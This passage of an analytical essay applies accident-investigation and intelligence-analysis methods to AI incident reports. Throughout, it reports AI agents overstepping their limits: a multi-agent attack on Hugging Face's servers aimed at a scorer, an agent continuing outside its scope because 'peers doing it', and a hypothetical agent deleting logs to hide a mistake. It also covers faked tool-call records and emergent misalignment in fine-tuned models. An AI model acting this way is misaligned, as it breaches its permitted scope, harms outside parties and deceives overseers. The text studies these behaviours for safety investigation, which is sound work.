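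A tool like this could spot omissions with little effort, but it reads only the explanation, so it can't detect an experiment that went wrong. Lan and colleagues give an example, an invented study of a model that identifies possible heart attacks. The study has sensible test prompts and proper baselines, and the auditors reproduce its main results. But it measures success by the probability the model gives to "urgent". When the auditors compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. The study would have passed a checklist that required only a causal test. The models that coded claims for Joshi and colleagues also gave widely varying results, which is another reason not to rely on one model's verdict.

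### GRADE's criteria as interpretability tests

GRADE already lets raters change the starting level to suit the question. *Hypertension in older adults in Africa*, a review of how common high blood pressure is, started prevalence studies at moderate and long-term prognosis studies at high. Neither kind is a randomised trial, which would be the wrong way to find out how common a disease is. Similarly, a probe study could start at high for the claim that a model's activations contain some information, and at low for the claim that this information causes a behaviour. Replays with and without an intervention should start at high for the causal claim, because they are the nearest thing to a randomised trial.

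| GRADE criterion | Test for an interpretability study |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did the researchers choose the feature on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another? Did they compare it with random features and a randomised network? |
| Inconsistency | Does the result recur with a newly trained autoencoder, another kind of intervention and, if the claim is general, other models? |
| Indirectness | Did they test the right version of the model, on realistic tasks, with changes about as large as those that occur naturally? |
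| Imprecision | Is the margin of error small after allowing for the number of different prompts and training runs, and not just the number of answers? |
| Publication bias | Did they report how many features and settings they tried, including those that did nothing? |
| Large effect | Is the effect far larger than that of random features at the same strength? |
| Dose-response | Does the effect grow steadily with the strength of the intervention while the output remains coherent? |
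| Confounding that hides an effect | Did removing the feature change the behaviour even though backup routes could have compensated? |
| Uniqueness (not in GRADE) | Did they look for other explanations that fit equally well? |

The three reasons to raise a rating would mostly help studies that start with a low rating. They wouldn't cancel out a serious flaw in an experiment that starts with a high one.

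### Grading the persona-features work

One of the best-known claims about an internal cause concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that training on bad advice about subjects like health or car maintenance has the same effect. They attributed the effect to features that represent misaligned characters.

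They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to measure how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might provoke misaligned answers. They then steered GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. They called one particularly effective feature the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original model towards it caused misaligned answers, and steering fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them.

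Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four models with publicly available weights. They also selected features partly by label, looking for topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. Both studies bear on several claims, which deserve different grades.

| Claim | Start | Changes | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
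| Steering along the toxic persona feature changes how often GPT-4o gives misaligned answers to the test prompts | High | Down one for risk of bias | Moderate |
| Other models have features with a similar effect | High | Down one for inconsistency | Moderate |
| Fine-tuning on bad advice causes misalignment partly by making these features more active | High | Down one for indirectness and one for inconsistency | Low |
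| These features are *the* mechanism of emergent misalignment | High | The same two steps, and down one for uniqueness | Very low |
| The feature represents a toxic persona | Low | None | Low |

**The effect in GPT-4o.** The risk of bias comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the features. They steered along 1,000 features, kept the ten with the largest effects, and reported those effects on the same 44 prompts. Some of the ten will have done well partly by luck, so the reported effects are probably overstated. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the features were selected for causing misalignment in the original model but could also be used to suppress it in fine-tuned models. A test on new prompts could justify raising the grade to high, but outsiders can't run one because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights.

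**Similar features in other models.** Vetter and colleagues found features that could cause misalignment in all four models. Steering along the most effective one, in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They also ran the random comparison that this kind of claim needs, steering each model along 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. In the three models for which they give figures, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, even at their most effective strength, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected features. This is good evidence that the misaligned answers aren't just a side effect of steering.

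The results were uneven, though. Only a fifth of the selected features caused any misalignment, and Llama and Qwen had the fewest of these. The reported figures for the random comparison do not include Gemma 3 27B, which had the most striking result. Its 62% rate is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from 240 answers to only eight questions, and the experiments used a single random seed.

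Three of the four effective features in Llama had already appeared in work by Arditi and Chen (2025), whose autoencoder Vetter and colleagues used for that model. The overlap therefore shows that two ways of searching the same set of features lead to similar results, but not that a newly trained autoencoder would find those features again.

Wang and colleagues write that bad training data produces misalignment "by activating" certain features inside the model. This is a stronger claim than that the features become more active during fine-tuning and that steering along them has an effect. Steering experiments use whatever strength works best, which may be much larger than the change fine-tuning made. A more direct test would take a misaligned model, return the features to their original levels without changing the rest of the model, and measure how much misalignment remained.

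Results from the open models give another reason for doubt. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature rose during fine-tuning and how strong its effect was when steered, though we might expect one if fine-tuning worked by strengthening these features. Steering the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to suppress it reliably in models fine-tuned on different subjects. These results don't rule out the explanation, because a small rise in an influential feature could matter more than a large rise in an unimportant one, but they make it hard to rate the evidence above low.

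Steering results don't show that any one feature is the only mechanism of misalignment, because steering can produce or suppress misalignment in several ways. The three most effective features in Gemma 2 each caused a different kind of bad behaviour, including declarations of world domination and rigid pronouncements about gender. Researchers could also make misaligned models behave better by amplifying features related to safety or to the model's role as an assistant. The word "control" in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper could mean that steering along the features changes misalignment, which deserves a moderate grade, or that misalignment normally depends on them, which doesn't. Joshi and colleagues list "controls" as a typical overstatement in steering studies.

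The evidence for the "toxic persona" label is observational, because Wang and colleagues chose the label in the usual way, from the texts that activate the feature most. They also trained a version of another model, o3-mini, to give bad answers, and it sometimes wrote in its chains of thought about taking on a "bad boy" persona. This gives the label some support, but it is the model's own account of its reasoning, and it comes from a different model. In the open models, features that researchers had picked partly for their labels worked better than random ones, so those labels carried some useful information.

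Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for the texts that most activated the features. They found many stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning models on these texts didn't reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. The label could still be right, since the format of the training data may matter as much as its subject. But training a model on texts that activate a feature evidently doesn't always produce the corresponding behaviour.

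Other raters could reasonably disagree with some of these grades. One might leave the first claim at high because the suppression results largely deal with the selection problem. Another might start the third claim at low because the evidence linking fine-tuning to the features is observational. Someone would need to repeat Mustafa and colleagues' experiment with interpretability papers to find out how much these disagreements matter. They matter less if each grade comes with its reasons, because a reader who rejects one step can work out the grade without it.

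The choice of claim affects the grade more than any single step does. Suppose a company reports that its model gave dangerous advice because fine-tuning had activated a toxic persona. That report relies on the third claim, which has only low-grade evidence, and it also needs evidence that the persona feature made the difference in that incident.

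## What does a probable-cause finding in an accident report establish?

Accident investigators have long experience of explaining single events that nobody can repeat. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in other kinds of transport. For each, it tries to determine a probable cause, which is a formal statement of what most likely produced the accident. It may add contributing factors, which are conditions that made the accident more likely or worse.

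### From evidence to probable cause

According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, investigators gather facts from the site, records and interviews. Specialists then piece together the sequence of events and draft a report with a proposed probable cause. A senior official can approve some reports, but the Board's members vote on others at a public meeting. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) explained that the members and staff were meeting for the first time to discuss the draft on the January 2025 collision over the Potomac River. At these meetings, people who did not write the analysis question it in public before it becomes official. The NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, whereas Anthropic published its July diagnosis about a week after starting its review and revised it six weeks later.

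Manufacturers, airlines and others with technical knowledge can join an NTSB investigation as parties. They sign a form that forbids them to withhold any relevant information from the Board, whereas METR worked under terms that let OpenAI redact what METR published. Parties may also propose findings and a probable cause, under a rule that appears alongside *Testimony of Board Employees* (2012) in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company whose product may have failed can therefore argue its case, but the Board determines the probable cause.

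The findings are the separate conclusions investigators draw from the evidence, and the probable cause is a short statement based on some of them. For the Potomac collision, which killed 67 people, KION reported that investigators presented more than 70 findings. Many concerned events long before the flight, including the years of warnings about helicopter traffic that Fields, Funk and White (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators say DCA midair collision followed years of ignored warnings*. A probable cause of a few sentences can't convey all this, so the findings are a better guide than the probable cause to what an investigation has established.

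The word "probable" in these findings does not refer to a fixed standard of proof. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, reviewed the NTSB in 2000 and quoted its manual, which defined the probable cause as what "most probably caused the accident to occur". They found that the standard rose with the publicity an accident received. In the most prominent cases, people inside and outside the agency sometimes wanted proof close to the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". Two probable-cause findings can therefore look equally firm even though the NTSB required much stronger evidence for one of them.

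### Prevention, blame and the courts

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for aircraft accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, and any judicial proceedings should be separate from it. The annex defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and states that identifying them does not imply fault. In its manual, ICAO tells investigators to word causes so as to minimise any suggestion of blame, but not to leave a cause out just because someone might infer blame from it.

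American law supports this separation with a rule of evidence. Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a Board accident report in a civil action for damages arising from the accident. The rule covers the report that contains the Board's conclusions, but courts may still admit the investigators' factual reports, as eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* explains. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge struck both a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it.

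The rule encourages candour in two ways. Companies and crews hold much of the evidence, and they would have more reason to withhold it if a jury could hear the Board's conclusions. Investigators can also name a cause they consider probable without having to defend it as proof of negligence. But lawyers can still use the factual reports, hire their own experts and follow the Board's reasoning, which is why people RAND interviewed called the findings a "roadmap to liability". The rule also doesn't cover criminal trials.

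This rule doesn't protect an AI developer that publishes its own incident report. If the developer writes that its training made a model reckless, people harmed by the model may try to use that sentence against it. The developer therefore has a reason to describe an internal cause in mild wording, or to emphasise a misconfigured test instead. Readers can't assume that mild wording reflects only weak evidence.

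### Existence, influence and importance

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has set out its standard of proof more precisely. Its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (Walker and Bills, 2008) describes three tests that investigators apply to each suspected factor. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the invented case of the deleted logs.

| Test | Question | Some of the criteria | For a concealment feature |
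|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Was the event or condition present? | Direct measurements; symptoms; other explanations of the evidence | Was the feature active, and does it represent concealment? |
| Influence | Did it affect the accident or another contributing factor? | Timing; what happened when it was removed; whether the problem would probably have occurred anyway | Would the logs probably have survived without it? |
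| Importance | If influence isn't proven, is the factor still worth pursuing? | How often it has occurred before; how widely it could recur; existing safeguards | Could it lead to cover-ups in other tasks? |

A factor that passes the first two tests is a contributing factor. One that exists and matters for safety but fails the influence test is an "other factor that increased risk". The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* says this category includes both factors that probably did not contribute and factors with too little evidence to tell. An AI report that uses the category should separate the two, because finding a feature harmless in tests is very different from never having tested it.

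Walker and Bills drew partly on Hill's lecture for their criteria. They also require investigators to complete a table for every key finding, listing each item of evidence, its strengths and weaknesses, and whether it supports or opposes the finding. Investigators must include the evidence against the finding and ask what they would have expected to see but didn't. The ATSB keeps these tables internal, but an AI developer could usefully publish its own, since outsiders usually can't examine the model themselves.

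To pass the tests, a factor must "probably" have existed and "probably" have had an influence. The ATSB originally defined "probable" as a likelihood of 75% or more. In early 2007 it lowered this to more than 66%, to match the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, and its current terminology page gives 66% or more. This threshold lies between the usual civil standard of more than 50% and the criminal standard. A coroner investigating a 2005 air crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, objected that nobody can measure judgements about human behaviour so precisely. The ATSB replied that the figure was only a guide to what "probable" means, and that a court's "more likely than not" requires the same kind of estimate. The reply is convincing, because omitting the number would make the judgement vaguer but no easier.

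A factor passes the influence test if the outcome would probably not have occurred without it. The probability of necessity measures this, and investigators can sometimes calculate it for AI incidents. In the replays of the attack that AISI investigated, it was at least 84% for the missing warning, which would therefore count as a contributing factor. The concealment feature in the invented case would fail the test, because its probability of necessity was only 16–21%.

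The threshold applies to each link in a chain of causes, and this can make a factor look more influential than it was. Walker and Bills use the example of a ship that runs aground. The shift roster may have caused fatigue, and the fatigue may have caused the first mate's mistake. If each link has a probability of 67%, the probability that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as

0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45.

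The roster would still be a contributing factor, because it probably contributed to the fatigue. The ATSB prefers this method because the causes most worth fixing are often several steps from the accident, so a direct connection is hard to prove.

People may misread a finding about one link in a causal chain as a finding about the whole chain. After the Lockhart River crash, the ATSB found that weaknesses in oversight by Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), had contributed to its failure to detect the airline's poor safety management. CASA's chief executive announced that he did not accept that CASA had caused the errors on the flight deck, but the ATSB had not claimed that it had. A report on an AI model's training could easily be misread in the same way. Dropping some training tasks may have contributed to a model's recklessness, and the recklessness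 to an attack, even if it is not probable that keeping the tasks would have prevented the attack. An AI report should therefore state which link each probability describes.

It should also define "contributing factor", because organisations define the term very differently. The ATSB uses it for a factor whose removal would probably have prevented the accident, made it less serious or prevented another contributing factor. Walker and Bills quote a NASA definition in which removing a contributing factor would not by itself have prevented the accident.

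A general tendency is not enough to pass the tests. The ATSB accepted that many experts might think poor coordination between the pilots had probably contributed to the Lockhart River crash. But without a cockpit voice recording, it did not consider the evidence sufficient for that finding.

### TWA 800: a certain explosion and an uncertain spark

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, broke up off Long Island soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators recovered more than 95% of the aircraft and rebuilt a large section of it in a hangar. They considered whether a bomb or missile had caused the breakup. Some pieces carried traces of explosives, but the wreckage showed none of the distinctive damage that a bomb or missile warhead would have caused.

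In its August 2000 report, the NTSB stated without qualification that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded, but said it could not determine with certainty what had ignited the vapour. Of the sources it had evaluated, it called a short circuit outside the tank "the most likely". The short circuit could have sent excessive voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring.

With this wording, the Board reports its uncertainty honestly but doesn't give a probability. The ATSB leaves phrases like "the most likely explanation" out of its probability scale because they only rank explanations against one another. If investigators gave the short circuit a 40% chance and four other sources 15% each, the short circuit would be the most likely source, but there would still be a 60% chance that the source was one of the others. A report on an AI incident that calls a feature the most likely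 internal cause should therefore also give the probability that it was the cause.

The Board could recommend a remedy without identifying the spark. It said that the principle of preventing tank explosions solely by eliminating every source of ignition had contributed to the accident. It also criticised the placing of heat sources under the tank with no means of keeping the vapour from becoming flammable. In 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required many airliners to have less flammable tanks, which reduces the danger from any spark. Similarly, a developer could prevent an agent from deleting more logs by removing its permission to do so, whichever feature was responsible. Suppressing one feature would work only if the developer had identified the right one.

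### EgyptAir 990: actions without a motive

On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic on its way from New York to Cairo, killing all 217 people on board. The Egyptian aircraft came down in international waters, and Egypt asked the NTSB to lead the investigation. The recorders showed that the relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected. The engines then went to idle, and the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt an aircraft up or down, pushed the nose down. After the captain returned, the left and right elevators moved in opposite directions, as they would if one pilot were pulling back on the controls while the other pushed forward.

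The main rival explanation was a mechanical failure in the elevator system. The NTSB compared the flight data with the effects of several possible failures and concluded that none explained the dive. In its probable-cause statement of March 2002, it attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said that the reason for his actions "was not determined". Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected the main finding, arguing that a mechanical failure remained plausible and that nothing showed he had meant to crash the aircraft.

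The NTSB's statement separates behaviour, mechanism and motive, which AI reports often combine. The NTSB was sure of the behaviour, a dive from normal flight, and sure enough of the mechanism to attribute the dive to a pilot's inputs instead of a broken part. It drew no conclusion about the motive. Investigators of an AI incident could likewise conclude that the agent certainly deleted the logs, that a particular feature probably contributed, and that the evidence does not show whether the agent meant to conceal its mistake. METR's statement that the Hugging Face attack "seemed primarily motivated by" curiosity about a scorer would be easier to judge if METR had rated its confidence in the motive separately from its confidence that the attack happened, which nobody disputes.

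Writing "was not determined" was also better than calling a motive "possible". Walker and Bills tell investigators not to use words for low probability when they lack evidence. "Unlikely" should mean that the evidence counts against an explanation. If there isn't enough evidence to estimate a probability, investigators should say so in the report.

Annex 13 lets the other states in an investigation comment on the draft report and ask that any comments the investigators don't accept appear with the final version. AI reports could give developers and outside evaluators the same right. A dissent does not show that a finding is weak, especially when the dissenter has something to lose. In this case, Egypt owned the airline and an American company had built the aircraft. But if both sides publish their reasoning, other experts can check which explanation fits the recorded data.

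### Tempe: a visible software fault and a distracted operator

In March 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was a human operator whose job was to take over if needed. According to the car's logs, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

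Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, to avoid braking for false alarms.

In November 2019 the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, where Herzberg crossed the road, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The changing classifications appeared in the findings but not in the statement of probable cause.

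The logs were unusually good evidence of an internal cause because engineers had defined categories such as "bicycle" in advance and had written the code that used them to predict movement. By contrast, researchers who label a feature "concealment" have to infer both what it means and how the model uses it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system for AI incidents modelled partly on the NTSB. Government investigators would get some access to a model's internals, but mainly to speed up behavioural tests, because interpretability tools could not yet reliably explain why a model produced a given output.

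The Board had good grounds for including the operator, since it found that an attentive one would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The same reasoning also supports naming causes in the car's design. Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car was driving itself. In simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Since more than one change would probably have saved Herzberg, the Board's decision to put the operator first did not follow from the evidence alone.

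An AI report should therefore list an internal cause as a separate finding, with its own level of certainty, even if the headline cause is something else, such as the misconfigured test in Anthropic's July post.

### One cause or many?

Critics object that a probable-cause finding draws attention to the last person who could have prevented an accident, and away from the organisation that put them in that position. Walker and Bills cite a 2007 analysis of American airline accidents in which few of the factors in investigation reports concerned organisations or their safeguards. They think this is partly because the NTSB judges each factor by its direct connection to the accident.

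NTSB reports also contain contributing factors, findings and recommendations, and a probable cause can itself describe an organisation's failures, so the format isn't limited to blaming individuals. In January 2024 a panel came off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. The Air Current notes that the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. People who read only the headline of a report like the one on Tempe can still miss what the rest of it says about other causes.

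The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) does not rank contributing factors. When a Boeing 747 ran off a runway in Bangkok in 1999, critics thought the ATSB should have emphasised the captain's decision to cancel a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). The ATSB had identified four other crew actions without which the accident would probably not have happened, and had traced them to wider problems that the airline could fix. It argued that calling one action the most important was a value judgement that would distract from those problems. However, CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, doubted that anyone could convey such a complex explanation in a one-page media release. AI developers could address both concerns by giving each factor its own probability and choosing the headline according to what needs fixing, provided they disclose how they chose it.

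Another objection is that investigators find what their method leads them to look for. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel argued this in 2009 after studying eight Swedish investigation manuals, each of which reflected assumptions about how accidents happen. CASA had already complained that the ATSB's model, adapted from the psychologist James Reason's work on organisational accidents, was biased towards blaming organisations such as CASA. The ATSB replied that it used the model only to suggest possible factors, which then had to pass the tests, and that most of its investigations found no problems at the higher organisational levels. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), two independent assessments concluded that most of the criticism of the ATSB's methods was unwarranted.

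The ATSB had earlier been criticised for looking too hard at organisations, but a later case suggests that the model did not push every investigation towards them. Senators at an Australian parliamentary inquiry examined the agency's report on an air ambulance that had ditched off Norfolk Island in 2009. The ATSB again defended its way of judging causes link by link, but in 2013 the senators criticised the report for concentrating on the crew and paying too little attention to the operator and the regulator. The ATSB reopened the case and in 2017 published a much longer report that covered both in more depth.

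The standard of proof also affects what investigators find. Walker and Bills contrast two researchers who both judge each link in an accident's causal chain separately. Andrew Hopkins requires each link to be more likely than not, and he has traced accidents in several industries to high-level organisational problems. Peter Ladkin requires near certainty and has identified few causes beyond the immediate safeguards. If an AI developer required near certainty for internal causes but only probability for configuration errors, it would blame configuration errors even when the evidence for an internal cause was equally good.

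Testing each candidate cause carefully protects against accepting a wrong one, but it can't reveal a cause that nobody has proposed. Interpretability researchers tend to suggest features, and engineers who maintain test environments tend to suggest faulty settings. An investigation run by only one of these groups could apply all of the ATSB's tests correctly and still miss the cause.

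## How should a report list and rule out rival explanations?

Intelligence analysts also risk settling on a plausible explanation before anyone has proposed the right one. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US analysts to identify and assess plausible alternatives to their conclusions. The directive doesn't prescribe a method, but the National Academies describe Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) as perhaps the best-known structured technique in the field. Heuer designed ACH for analysts who tend to pick a favourite explanation and then look for evidence that fits it (*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, CIA, 1999).

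### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps. Analysts start by listing every reasonable hypothesis, preferably in a group whose members have different backgrounds. They should drop a hypothesis early only if there is positive evidence against it, because if they drop one for lack of supporting evidence, nobody will look for that evidence later. In the invented case of the deleted logs, the list might include concealment, routine tidying and a misread instruction.

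In the second step, analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. They then draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and fill it in one row at a time, asking whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis doesn't help them choose. Heuer compares this to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The agent's delete command has the same problem, because concealment and tidying would both produce it. If the agent had first copied the logs to a backup folder where its user would see them, that would fit tidying much better than concealment.

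In the fourth step, analysts reword the hypotheses where necessary and set aside evidence that doesn't help tell them apart. Next they work down the columns, trying to disprove each hypothesis. Heuer ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it first, because analysts can easily compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable explanation. He treats this ranking as rough, since some items matter more than others. The analysts then check whether the conclusion would still hold if a few critical items turned out to be wrong. Finally, they report how likely each hypothesis is, explain why they rejected the alternatives, and name future observations that would change their minds.

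Heuer uses India's 1998 nuclear tests to discuss the phrase "there is no evidence that". American intelligence agencies had seen no indication that India would test soon. Heuer thought the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any evidence if India was hiding its preparations.

METR had to consider whether agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked records on a large scale. At least 96 of the transcripts it studied contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command or output was not the real one. The fakes it found were all small tests, but a good enough fake might leave no trace in a transcript. METR argued that if agents had tried large-scale faking, it would probably have found some attempts of intermediate sophistication, and it found none. This is a good reason to think large-scale faking is unlikely, but METR rightly added that it could not rule this out.

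### Does the method work?

Researchers have tested ACH little for such a popular method. In an early test in 2000, Air Force sergeant Robert Folker compared it with less formal approaches and found that it offered a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006).

A later experiment was much less encouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work without it. The analysts judged how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and how common certain traits were among its members, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. The analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps, and they were less likely than the others to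 use the sizes of the tribes. The evidence was mixed on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compares the two groups' accuracy in the same experiment. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. Both papers analyse the same fifty people, so together they are a single test of the method.

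Two other studies also failed to show a benefit. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received evidence. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants with and without the method favoured questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no bias towards guilt for ACH to correct. Those using ACH also seemed not to apply it properly.

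Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards. The analysts' probabilities often didn't add up to 100%, so the researchers made the smallest changes that would correct this. For example, if an analyst gave three exclusive explanations 60%, 40% and 30%, the correction would subtract ten points from each. The researchers then averaged the corrected answers across analysts, and the two steps together cut the average error by 61%.

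Investigators of an AI incident could do the same by writing down their probabilities separately before discussing them. Averaging their estimates would help less if they had all relied on the same faulty summary, because averaging can't remove a shared error.

The experiment gives investigators a reason not to treat the count of inconsistencies as conclusive, but ACH may still be useful for incident reports. The task came with a complete list of hypotheses, so it couldn't test whether the method helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. It also couldn't test whether outsiders find it easier to check a conclusion when they can see the matrix. These two possible benefits are the best reasons for a developer to publish a matrix.

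### Seven rivals to an internal cause

Much the same rival explanations come up in most AI incidents, so an investigator who blames a feature can start with those. The table applies seven of them to the claim that a concealment feature caused the agent to delete the logs. Each comparison needs enough replays to detect a difference large enough to matter.

| Rival explanation | How it might apply to the deleted logs | Observation that would rule it out |
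|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured environment | A faulty tool listed the logs as temporary files | The agent deletes them just as often once the tool is repaired |
| Ambiguous instructions | The user asked for a tidy server | It deletes them just as often when told to keep all logs |
| Belief that the setting was simulated | The agent thought nobody used the server | It deletes them just as often after accepting unmistakable evidence that the server is real |
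| Influence from other agents | Another agent suggested the deletion | It deletes them just as often when its replays omit the other agent's messages |
| Chance in sampling | An unusual draw of words led to a rare action | It deletes them in most replays from a point before it formed the plan |
| A different internal component | A feature for tidying files drove the deletion | Removing the concealment feature stops the deletion without changing the tidying feature's activity, and removing the tidying feature has no effect |
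| Artefact of the intervention | Removing any feature would have disrupted the agent | Removing random features of the same size has no effect, and the agent still does its other work normally without the concealment feature |

Counting the internal cause, the list has eight hypotheses, and Heuer warned that more than seven may be unmanageable. He suggested grouping some hypotheses for a first pass, and investigators could start by treating the environment and the instructions as one hypothesis.

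Some of these tests are easy to misread because a misconfigured environment may be necessary for the harm without explaining what the agent tried to do. If Anthropic's tests had been properly isolated from the internet, no outside company would have been harmed, but the models might still have attempted the same attacks inside the sandbox. So investigators should count attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

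A model's belief that its setting is simulated is also an internal state, so evidence for that belief doesn't show that the cause lay outside the model. The belief competes with other internal causes, such as a disposition to conceal mistakes. Ruling it out requires giving the model unmistakable evidence that the setting is real, as Anthropic did when it told Mythos 5 outright in replays that the host was real.

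Chance can explain one part of an incident and not another. Luck in sampling can't explain why about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but it may well explain why one particular agent found working credentials on the internet. Without those credentials, the attack might have taken a different course or never begun.

The influence of other agents is particularly hard to isolate. METR found that participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the message board to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The agents may have been following the crowd, or they may have joined because they had just learned that the attack worked, which could have persuaded an agent acting alone. Replays could separate the two explanations by giving some agents the technical discovery without any sign that others were using it.

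### "Ruled out" and "not needed"

Several explanations for an AI incident can be true together, but analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) treats them as rivals. One agent in the Hugging Face attack recognised that it was going outside its intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A broken task and the influence of other agents both appear in its reasoning, and neither rules out that the agent was also disposed to keep going regardless of the limits.

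Testing only one factor at a time can therefore be a mistake. Suppose the agent had a concealment feature and received an ambiguous instruction, and researchers replayed the incident with and without each one. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Ambiguous instruction | Clear instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature intact | 90% deleted the logs | 88% |
| Feature removed | 87% | 5% |

Either the instruction or the feature is enough to produce the deletion, so changing just one of them lowers the rate only slightly. Clarifying the instruction lowers it by two points, and removing the feature lowers it by three. An investigator might conclude from the first result that the instruction had nothing to do with the deletion, but the same reasoning would rule out the feature too. The small drop shows that the instruction was not needed, because the feature would have led to deletion without it,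 but it doesn't rule out the instruction as a cause.

To rule out the instruction as a cause, the investigator would have to show that clarifying it makes no difference, either with the feature intact or with it removed. The same applies to the environment, belief in a simulation and the influence of other agents. An incident may also require two causes together. The attack in AISI's tests probably needed both Mythos 5 and the absence of a warning, so neither explanation ruled out the other. Investigators can allow for this by adding a column for "both" to the matrix.

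The distinction affects what a developer should fix. In the invented example, suppressing the feature would achieve almost nothing unless the developer also clarified the instruction.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

METR's explanation for the attack, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and not to steal answers, is a good case for a small matrix. METR didn't publish one, and another analyst might mark some cells differently.

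| METR's evidence | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | Mainly to steal answers | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could already generate the flags | Consistent | Inconsistent | Yes |
| Many were confident that their task was impossible | Consistent | Inconsistent | Yes, since such a task has no proper solution to steal |
| They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag | Consistent | Partly inconsistent | Somewhat, since a stolen method might still have helped |
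| They sought private datasets of other agents' runs | Consistent | Consistent | No |
| An AI analysis of 100 agents found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs | Consistent | Consistent | Hardly |
| The same analysis judged the scorer to be the primary motive of about 60%, and solutions or records that of about 30% | Consistent | Inconsistent | Yes, if the analysis is reliable |
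| The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find logs of earlier attempts at its exact task | Partly inconsistent | Consistent | Slightly, in favour of stealing answers |

The scorer explanation ranks first under Heuer's rule because less of the evidence conflicts with it. The row with the largest numbers does very little to separate the explanations, because if 97 of the 100 agents had one motive and 89 had the other, at least 86 had both. The evidence suggests which motive was stronger, but it doesn't show that the agents had no interest in answers.

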